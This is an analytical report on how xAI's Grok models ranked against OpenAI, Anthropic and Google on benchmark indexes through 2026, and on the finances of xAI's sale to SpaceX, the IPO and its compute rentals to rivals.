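In February 2026 two former employees described xAI as "stuck in the catch-up phase", and the best long-run measure of AI models, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, supports their view. Epoch lists the models that set a record on the index when they came out, using scores as they stood on 1 September 2026, with one list for reasoning models and another for the earlier kind. Together the lists name 23 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI made 14 of them, Google five, Anthropic four and xAI none.

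Grok 3 arguably belongs on the second list, which covers non-reasoning models. Epoch AI counts every model released after 27 February 2025 as a reasoning model, and it dates Grok 3 to 9 April 2025, probably because developers had to wait for access. Grok 3's score of 139.1 is higher than any on that list, which ends with GPT-4.5 at 137.6. If Epoch AI had used the launch date of 17 February, Grok 3 would probably have led it for a while. Grok 3 would not have led overall, because OpenAI's o1 already had a score of 142.7.

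The table compares Grok 3 and each later Grok that Epoch AI has scored with the best model available on the day that Grok was released. It leaves out the small Grok 3 mini. The last column gives the time since any developer first released a model that scored higher than that Grok.

| Grok model | Date in Epoch AI's data | Score | Best model that day | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | 139.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | 4 months |
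| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 3 months |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 144.6 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 6 months |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 152.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 3 months |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 8 months |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 7 months |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 6 months |

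xAI did keep improving its models. Grok 4.6 scored about nine points more than Grok 4, which had come out 13 months earlier, a rate of roughly 8.5 points a year. But Epoch AI finds that the record itself has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so xAI lost ground while making progress.

### How Grok 4 could come first and still miss the record

Grok 4 led on several tests in July 2025, including ARC-AGI-2 and the Artificial Analysis index, but it is missing from the record list because Epoch AI's index combines results from different benchmarks. Grok 4 was first on some benchmarks and well down on others, such as FrontierMath, where it scored below one of OpenAI's smaller models. Its combined score was 146.9, just under OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 and o3-pro at 147.5. Epoch AI's 90% range for Grok 4 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so it may have been as good as either. Grok 4.6 was more clearly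 behind Claude Fable 5, since the top of its range is a point below the bottom of Claude Fable 5's.

Even if Grok 4 had been slightly better and taken the lead, GPT-5 would have overtaken it after 29 days. Epoch AI found that only GPT-4 has ever held the top place for about a year, and that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months.

The release dates also limit how much xAI could have gained by hurrying. Grok 4's score would have been a record only if xAI had released the model before o3, which came out on 16 April 2025, twelve weeks before Grok 4. Launching before the safeguards were ready saved six weeks at most. To set a record, Grok 4.5 would have had to come out seven months earlier, and no safety test or report that xAI is known to have put off takes nearly that long. The time saved could add up over several models if a company moved its safety staff to other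 work, but safety teams are typically small compared with the rest of a large developer.

### Cheap models, and a slow winter

xAI released Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 as a budget model, so OpenAI's small model, GPT-5 mini, is a fairer comparison than GPT-5. Grok 4 Fast scored about one point below GPT-5 mini's 145.9 on Epoch AI's index, and their ranges overlap.

xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, but Epoch AI has no score for it. Google released Gemini 3 Pro a day later, and it set a new Epoch record of 153.1. AIgazine, a minor outlet, reports that the fast version of Grok 4.1 scored about 64 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 90% to 96% less to run than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. That score may not be comparable with the 73 that Grok 4 had in July, and the report is stronger evidence of the model's low cost than of its quality.

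Epoch AI dates Grok 4.20 to 17 February 2026, seven weeks before the date on xAI's system card for it. It scored five points higher than Grok 4, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models on 5 February, and Google followed on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 154.6. Anthropic's medium-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out on the same day as Grok 4.20 and had almost exactly the same score.

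Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis got different results when they compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.20. Epoch AI scored Grok 4.3 almost three points lower, but it tested a beta version, which may explain the difference, and the ranges for the two scores overlap slightly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.3 scored higher on its index and cost about 20% less to test. Most of the gain was in GDPval-AA, a comparison of office work that models carry out with tools, where Grok's Elo rating rose by 321 points to 1,500. By the standard Elo formula, the new model should win about 86% of direct comparisons with the old one.

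The disagreement matters little for xAI's standing, because Grok 4.3 was far behind on both measures. It scored 38 points on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in July, at least 16 fewer than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within a week of the date Epoch AI gives for Grok 4.3.

### Grok 4.5 and 4.6 close most of the gap

Grok 4.5 was the largest step forward in this period. Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut* reports that xAI trained it with Cursor on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Musk called it "Opus-class", meaning as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus, but faster and cheaper.

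*SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 scored 54 points on the company's index, 16 more than Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the same version of the index. Grok 4.5 led all models on a test of customer service in banking, though it scored only 33%. On a separate index of coding agents, Grok 4.5 scored 76 points in xAI's own coding tool, Grok Build. This was one point less than Claude Fable 5 scored in Anthropic's tool, at about a fifth of the cost per task.

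The larger model also gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer, Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. On the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer 54% of the time instead of declining, up from 25% for Grok 4.3. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 16% to 26% of all questions. Artificial Analysis says this pattern is common in larger models.

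Grok 4.5 held fourth place for a day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a week later. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) shows that three newer models had passed Grok 4.5 by 17 July.

OpenAI might have overtaken xAI even sooner, but according to Republic World, it postponed GPT-5.6 in June because the US government wanted more testing on national security grounds. Despite this delay for safety tests, the best version of GPT-5.6 scored five points higher than Grok 4.5, which xAI launched without a system card. The delay did not put xAI in first place, because Claude Fable 5 had led the index since 9 June.

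Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. SiliconANGLE reports that xAI trained it for longer, on an artificial dataset meant to improve its reasoning, and used Grok 4.5 to help refine it. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's two best models. The firm wrote that the release brought xAI "back to the intelligence frontier". Grok 4.6 came second to Claude Opus 5 in office work and finished long assignments in about half as many steps.

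This was xAI's best result since Grok 4, but Epoch AI's score for the same model was six points below the record. The model's distance from the top differed considerably between the two indexes, partly because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis notes that Grok 4.6 was stronger at tasks that use tools than at pure reasoning, and its August index included several tests of tool use.

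### Harder tests reopen the gap

xAI released Grok 4.7 in September, by which time Artificial Analysis had made its index harder. The table keeps each comparison to scores from one version.

| Date | Grok | Others on the same version |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Grok 4.5, 54 | Claude Fable 5, 60; GPT-5.6 Sol, 59; Kimi K3, 57 |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6, 61 | Claude Opus 5, 63; Claude Fable 5, 62; GPT-5.6 Sol, 61 |
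| 1 September 2026 | Grok 4.6, 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66; Claude Opus 5, 63 |
| Late September 2026 | Grok 4.7, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| Late November 2026 | Grok 4.7, 35 | median for models comparable to Grok 4.6, 44 |

xAI's two-point gap to the leader in August had become a five-point gap by 1 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1. After the revision, the distance between Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 was 12 points. Rivals' new models account for some of that, and the new tests probably account for the rest.

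In August Grok 4.6 solved 88.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of completing software tasks by typing commands, about as many as the other leading models. The scores differed much more on the harder version 4.0. Grok 4.6 solved 21%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, while Anthropic published results of 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those two models are newer and Anthropic ran its own tests, so the results are not directly comparable, but differences in settings alone are unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

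When every good model solves nearly all of a test, small differences in score can hide large differences in ability. That would explain why Grok 4.6 looked level with its rivals in August but not in the autumn. Alternatively, xAI may have tuned the model to the kind of task in the old tests, as *Grok 4 Various Things* suspected of Grok 4. The published scores don't show which explanation is right. Grok 4.6 still beat Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 on the revised index, 44 to 32.

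The latest scores are worse. In late November Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*, a page that compares all of xAI's models, listed Grok 4.7 at 35 and Grok 4.6 at 31. By 1 December xAI had retired Grok 4.6, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* described it as below average, with a median of 44 for comparable models. On its highest setting, Grok 4.7 gained four points over Grok 4.6 but took about twice as long, at 25 minutes per task, and cost $7.77 per task compared with $4.68.

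### Grok 4.8 and the wait for Grok 5

In November 2025 Musk told an investor conference that Grok 5 would come out in the first quarter of 2026 and be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin on every measure, with some chance of reaching human intelligence. The Swedish news service Omni recalled the promise in June 2026, as SpaceX went public, in *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* ("The forgotten question amid the hype"). By then Grok 5 had been delayed several times and had no release date.

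Omni added that Grok 4 did worse in tests than models from more than ten competitors. The comparison was a little unfair, because xAI had released better models since Grok 4. When SpaceX listed its shares, five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba) were ahead of Grok 4.20 by Epoch AI's scores.

On 10 November 2026 Musk wrote that the next release, Grok 4.8, had completed the first and largest stage of its training and was in reinforcement learning, with scores "starting to climb". He planned a "soft rollout" later that week to users of Grok Bot, xAI's paid assistant. When someone on X asked how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he answered, "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece." He predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" in two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

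Musk's admission deserves more trust than his forecast. He made it despite a strong incentive to praise a product he was about to release, and he had access to test results that outsiders could not see. He gave no results for Grok 5, and the earlier date he had given for it had passed more than seven months before.

Anthropic also released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, the day before Musk wrote, and reported that it was better than its earlier models at almost everything it had tested. If Grok 5 arrives in January or February 2027 and beats Opus 5.5, it will have beaten a model about four months old.

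Grok 4.8 was reportedly still in beta testing on 29 November, with no public price, benchmark result or release date, according to the consultancy Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

### Price and paying users

xAI competes on price. It charges developers $2 for each million tokens (fragments of words) that they send to Grok 4.5 or 4.6, and $6 for each million that the model writes. Claude Opus 5 costs $5 and $25, and GPT-5.6 Sol $5 and $30. The cost of finishing a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well, and there Grok 4.5 was frugal. Artificial Analysis spent $0.31 per task on it in July, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

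OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 were also cheap, at $0.21 and $0.26 per task in the same week, and both scored only three points less than Grok 4.5. Buyers who wanted the most ability per dollar had a good but not overwhelming reason to consider Grok.

Grok Bot is xAI's clearest success with customers. The company introduced it in August 2026 as an assistant that keeps working on its own cloud computer after the user leaves. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) reports company figures showing that daily users rose from under 100,000 in early September to over 600,000 in late October. About 800,000 paying subscribers used it each week in October. Musk said he had never seen a product grow so fast.

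Two weeks later, on 1 November, he explained why xAI had tightened the weekly limits. "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue," he wrote to a user who had used up the weekly allowance with four days left. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Cuts Users Off Grok Bot Amid Worry Over Cost* notes that he gave no figures for cost or revenue.

Access comes with subscriptions to X at about $30, $100 or $200 a month, and with some Cursor plans. As a rough estimate, all 800,000 would bring in about $290 million a year if they paid $30 a month, and about $1.9 billion if they paid $200. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, and some of these people would subscribe to X anyway. By comparison, xAI's AI business spent $12.7 billion on data centres and equipment in 2025.

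The user figures don't separate companies from individuals, so they are little help in estimating how many businesses rely on Grok. Revenue is a better guide. Forkast claims that xAI earned more than 95% of its revenue in August 2026 by renting its chips to other companies. That share seems too high. The rents Forkast lists total about $2.2 billion a month, which would leave little more than $100 million for everything else. In 2025, xAI and X together averaged over $260 million a month in revenue. Forkast may have left out X's advertising. But even $260 million is small compared with the rents, and it includes far more than sales of Grok.

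Meta and OpenAI also lose vast sums on their AI work, according to The Independent, as quoted by IBTimes UK. But xAI also gives up rental income on the chips it uses to run Grok Bot. Teslarati reports that other AI developers would pay more for those chips than subscribers do.

### Why xAI fell behind

Musk attributes the latest delay to a software rewrite. Until this year xAI used JAX and SGLang, which are widely used tools for training and running models. For Grok 4.8, its engineers replaced both with their own C and C++ code for reinforcement learning and daily operation. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes him as saying that this "took some extra time". The explanation is plausible, since rewriting such a system is a large job, but it doesn't account for the test scores of models that xAI had already released with the old tools.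 Rivals had no such delay, so xAI's decision to rewrite everything while competing with them also needs explaining.

He gave data as a second cause, saying that the example answers that teach a model to follow instructions had needed "a lot of cleanup". Musk had made a similar complaint in July 2025, after the MechaHitler posts, when he wrote of "too much garbage" in the underlying model. xAI later said it had filtered the data for Grok 4.5 more strictly and removed duplicates. Grok 4.5 was much better, but it was also three times as large as its predecessor, by Musk's account, and Cursor had helped to train it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cleaner data contributed.

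Musk did not mention safety testing or a system card as a reason for the wait. According to Tesla Mag's *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (2026), he called the model "not yet incredible" but said its foundations were right this time, which suggests he thought the earlier ones were not.

The effect of staff losses is harder to judge. The departures announced in February 2026 may have contributed to the weakness of Grok 4.3 in April, but xAI was already behind when those people left. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, the best Grok model that Epoch AI had scored was still Grok 4, which was more than nine points lower. The biggest improvement, Grok 4.5, came five months after the departures. The loss of founders who left earlier may have hurt xAI sooner, but the lag could equally have caused some of the resignations, as the complaint about the "catch-up phase"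 implies.

A shortage of chips is the least likely cause, because xAI had enough to rent them to its competitors. Poor management could explain why a company with so much computing power kept missing its own dates, and Musk said in February that he was reorganising xAI to make it faster. But the evidence for this explanation comes mostly from former employees, some of them anonymous. Musk's broken promises about Grok 5 show that he announces dates too early, not that xAI builds models too slowly.

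## February to December 2026: sale to SpaceX, a stock-market listing and compute rented to rivals

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI with its own shares on 2 February 2026, valuing it at $250 billion. Four months later SpaceX sold shares to the public, and by the autumn its AI business had more revenue than Starlink, its satellite internet service. Most of that revenue probably came from renting chips to other AI developers, including Anthropic, whose models xAI was trying to catch up with.

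### How SpaceX and xAI agreed a price

The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to a person familiar with it who was quoted in Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Acquires His AI Company, xAI, In Record-Setting Deal*. xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of their own, and some executives could take $75.46 per share in cash instead. KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* reports that the combined company would price its shares at about $527. Fortune (2026) gives the exact figure, $526.59, but wrongly calls it the price of an xAI share.

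At $526.59 per SpaceX share and 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, the deal valued an xAI share at $75.46, the same price investors had paid in the Series E round announced four weeks earlier. Harici, citing the Financial Times, confirms that SpaceX based xAI's price on that round. xAI's owners therefore received no premium. The deal's total valuation of xAI was $20 billion above the $230 billion reported for Series E, probably because the deal counted more shares.

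Musk was the controlling shareholder of both xAI and SpaceX, and the deal moved quickly, according to The Information. Because he controlled both sides, the price is weaker evidence of what xAI was worth than an outside buyer's bid would be. An outside buyer who overpays loses money, but someone who controls both companies gets back as a seller much of what he overpays as a buyer. He may also have other reasons for the deal, such as giving a loss-making company access to a profitable one's cash.

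xAI's price is still better evidence than the one Musk set for X in March 2025, because outside investors had recently paid it. SpaceX's own price had less support. A recent share sale by insiders had valued SpaceX at $800 billion, and for the merger the figure rose to $1 trillion. At the lower figure xAI's shareholders would have received 24% of the combined company, but at the higher one they got only 20%. If the terms favoured anyone, they favoured SpaceX's existing shareholders.

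In return, those shareholders took on xAI's losses. In 2025 SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses together made an operating profit of $3.8 billion, while xAI and X lost $6.4 billion, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a later version of its prospectus. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) quotes Michael Sobel of Scenic Management, who said investors would have been "super stoked" about a "clean SpaceX IPO", but that a merger of several companies gave them pause.

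### The stock-market listing

In its prospectus, dated 3 June, SpaceX planned to sell about 556 million new shares at an expected $135 each to raise $75 billion. The expected price was 28% above the merger price of $526.59, which had become $105.32 when SpaceX split each share into five in May. The listing went ahead in June and was the largest on record, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026).

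At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion. That includes 1.3 billion shares that Musk keeps only if the company meets targets such as establishing a Martian colony of a million people. Without those shares, the figure is about $1.59 trillion.

The listing is stronger evidence than the merger because outside investors put in tens of billions of dollars. But they couldn't buy xAI on its own, so the share price doesn't show what they thought the AI business was worth. SpaceX encouraged them to value the AI business highly by estimating the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion a year and attributing $26.5 trillion of that to AI.

 

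Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, so shareholders who disliked how he ran Grok could sell their shares but not outvote him.

SpaceX published its first results as a listed company on 4 August. Revenue was $7.81 billion, above the $6.93 billion analysts had expected, and the loss was smaller than forecast. The shares still fell more than 8% in late trading, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* puts the drop at 11%. SiliconANGLE attributes the fall to capital spending of $18 billion, billions more than analysts had assumed. Insiders were also about to become free to sell their shares (Condon, 2026, *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream*), which can lower a share price by itself.

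Analysts responded to the results by sharply raising their forecasts of both earnings and capital spending (Patra and Kapadia, 2026, *SpaceX postQ*). The share price was about $146 in October, judging by an estimate that one share for each of America's 72 million children would cost $10.5 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

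Companies can be sued for hiding serious risks from investors, so a prospectus is usually franker than a product announcement. In its prospectus, SpaceX listed Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as risks, warning that they could produce explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also defended the modes as giving users more flexibility and control.

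SpaceX disclosed that authorities in several countries were investigating whether people had used its AI products to make sexualised images, including images of children, and that it faced proposed class actions. It said it could lose access to some markets as a result, "which has occurred in the past". An earlier draft of the disclosure contained a similar warning, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

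The prospectus describes two inquiries besides the investigations of X and Grok already covered. In February, the Irish Data Protection Commission began examining whether Grok's use of Europeans' personal data, including children's, was lawful. The US Federal Trade Commission was asking several companies how they had checked the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. SpaceX also warned that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores.

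SpaceX set aside $530 million for litigation, only part of it for cases over Grok's images, according to Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, a copy of a WIRED report. In early 2026, the company's AI business spent that much on data centres and equipment about every six days.

SpaceX wrote that AI laws in Europe, California and New York could delay or stop the release of new systems and force it to change or withdraw its "less constrained modes". The company thus admitted that safety rules might slow it down, though lawyers include almost every conceivable problem in such lists of risks. SpaceX didn't mention system cards in the passage, or the launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4 without them.

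Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group complained that the filing left out a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC also asked why SpaceX had not discussed testing whether xAI's assets had lost value. A group of nonprofits warned that xAI's poor safety record could become a liability for shareholders.

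Buyers could read all this before the listing, and it did not prevent a record sale. They may have thought the risk was small, or they may have wanted the rockets and satellites enough to accept it.

### The purchase of Cursor

In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and to work with it on AI models, including Grok. SpaceX also obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. If it had decided not to, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion: a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. SpaceX went ahead with the purchase, and Cursor was contributing to its revenue by the third quarter.

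At $135 a share, buying Cursor required about 444 million new shares, or roughly 3.4% of the merged company. xAI on its own, valued at $250 billion, would have had to issue shares worth nearly a quarter of its value. The merger and the listing therefore made the purchase much easier.

Besides revenue, Cursor offered data that SpaceX expected to improve Grok's training. Programmers who use Cursor's software leave a detailed record of their requests, corrections and design decisions. Grok 4.5, which Cursor helped to train, was xAI's biggest improvement of the year, although the model's larger size may account for much of the gain. The partnership is the best example of the data centres helping Grok, because SpaceX's offer to Cursor included access to chips.

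### Colossus 2 and its tenants

xAI kept expanding Colossus 2 after the sale. SpaceX says that it added a second cluster, with 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, in 64 days. The first two clusters used about 430 megawatts for computing, and SpaceX planned to add at least 220,000 more processors and over 400 megawatts. In January Musk had claimed a full gigawatt for Colossus 2 alone, but the June prospectus gives about one gigawatt for both Memphis sites together.

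By September Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts and ranked it as the largest AI data centre in operation. Epoch AI's estimate for the first cluster was 239 megawatts, compared with SpaceX's 210, probably because SpaceX counts only the computing equipment. Raising the planned 830 megawatts by the same proportion gives about 945, which nearly matches Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, so the expansion was probably running by September.

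In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 graphics processors across Colossus and Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity was being connected. The payments would total at least $44 billion over the full term. But after the first three months either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on about $3.75 billion of income at any time.

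SpaceX has less freedom with its own suppliers, from whom it rents computing power on multi-year contracts that it cannot cancel. If demand for AI fell, it might have to keep paying those suppliers after Anthropic had left.

The rent is about $46,000 per chip a year. Epoch AI estimates that, including the buildings, the first Colossus cost about $52,000 per chip and the first cluster of Colossus 2 about $83,000. The rent would cover those costs in roughly 14 to 22 months, not counting electricity, staff and repairs. The return would be very good if Anthropic stayed, but poor if it left after six months and nobody else would rent the chips at that price.

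Anthropic rented a large part of xAI's computing power. Epoch AI counted 200,000 chips at the first Colossus, and SpaceX lists 220,000 at Colossus 2 before the latest expansion. Anthropic's 325,000 chips would be about three-quarters of that total, or half after the expansion. SpaceX told investors that it had enough left for its own models and was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

Gerut also names Google as a tenant but gives no terms. The rents Forkast lists add up to about $2.2 billion a month, of which a little under $1 billion is from tenants other than Anthropic.

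### The third-quarter results

The table shows how the AI business, which includes X, changed during 2026. The figures up to March come from the prospectus. The second-quarter figures come from Gerut, The Next Web and ICTbusiness, and the third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
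|---|---|---|---|
| Average quarter of 2025 | $0.80bn | –$1.59bn | $3.18bn |
| January to March 2026 | $0.82bn | –$2.47bn | $7.72bn |
| April to June 2026 | $2.56bn | –$1.26bn | $15.8bn |
| July to September 2026 | $7.56bn | probably a small profit | $16.44bn |

Revenue was flat until Anthropic began paying rent for compute. In the second quarter, one buyer, which SpaceX identifies only as "Customer B", accounted for about $1.5 billion, or 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue. That equals three-fifths of the AI business's revenue. The Next Web concludes that the buyer was probably Anthropic.

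At the full rate, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, almost exactly half of the AI revenue. Payments from Google and any other tenants almost certainly brought rent to more than half. The share would have been 87% if every tenant on Forkast's list had paid the listed rent for the whole quarter, but some contracts may have started later.

The AI business's operating result for the third quarter is an estimate. SpaceX as a whole made $2.79 billion and its satellite internet business made $2.37 billion, which leaves about $0.4 billion for rockets and AI combined. EconoTimes reports that the AI business's revenue rose by $6.7 billion over the year and its costs by $4.6 billion. Measured from the average quarterly loss of 2025, that $2.1 billion improvement would give the AI business a profit of about $0.6 billion.

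Operating profit does not include the full cost of new data centres, because companies spread that cost over the years they use the equipment. SpaceX's capital spending in the quarter was $19.6 billion, 84% of it on AI. In the first nine months of 2026, the AI business spent about $40 billion on data centres and equipment and had revenue of about $11 billion. At the third-quarter rate, it would take little more than a year to spend everything SpaceX expected to raise from the listing. Analysts expect SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut.

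Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argues that businesses outside the technology industry must eventually pay for AI for this investment to make sense. EconoTimes notes that SpaceX doesn't disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses. Anthropic can pay its rent only as long as its own customers or investors supply the money.

### How much Grok earns

SpaceX does not report Grok's revenue separately. It split its AI business's third-quarter revenue into $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", which combines compute rent, Cursor and Grok. Subtracting Anthropic's $3.75 billion in rent leaves about $3.3 billion for Grok, Cursor and all the other tenants.

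Grok's revenue is easier to estimate from the first quarter, before SpaceX bought Cursor and began renting chips to Anthropic. The AI business had total revenue of $818 million that quarter. If advertising brought in about as much as it did in the third quarter, about $280 million came from Grok, paid accounts on X and everything else. That is consistent with Sacra's earlier estimate of $500 million a year, or $125 million a quarter. Grok has grown since, and Grok Bot has added subscribers, but Grok's revenue is probably still in the hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter.

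Grok's main competitors earn far more. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, both citing unnamed sources. Even at $500 million a quarter, Grok's revenue would be about 3% of either company's. Anthropic's rent payments to SpaceX are several times larger than Grok's likely revenue.

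Grok also had a smaller audience than ChatGPT. About 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026, while OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Grok had gained 28 million monthly users since December, a rise of nearly a third during the quarter of the image scandal, but the AI business's revenue was only $5 million higher than in the third quarter of 2025. SpaceX acknowledged in the prospectus that it had few AI customers compared with some competitors.

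### What xAI's owners gained, and what Grok did not

An investor who bought an xAI share for $11.97 in May 2024 held SpaceX stock worth about $97 at the expected listing price and $105 in October 2026, almost nine times the original investment. Series E investors, who had paid $75.46 a share, were ahead by about 39% after nine months. Both groups benefited from SpaceX's rockets and satellites as well as from AI, so their gains do not measure xAI's success alone.

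The data centres clearly contributed. They raised the business's quarterly revenue from about $800 million to more than $7 billion, and this growth did not depend on Grok becoming popular. Anthropic needs chips, electricity and a fast network, and whether Grok has a system card does not affect any of these.

The rentals helped Grok less. SpaceX told investors that, for complex tasks, computing power is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". By that reasoning, renting hundreds of thousands of chips to Anthropic helps a rival whose models were ahead of Grok. Yet xAI released its strongest models, Grok 4.5 and 4.6, after the rentals began, so renting out the extra chips was probably worth more than using them for Grok.

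The rentals also make Grok more expensive to develop. If xAI uses 100,000 processors for a year to train a new model, SpaceX gives up about $4.6 billion in rent at the price Anthropic pays. SpaceX can take capacity back by giving notice, but Grok would have to improve a lot and attract many more paying customers to make up for the lost rent.
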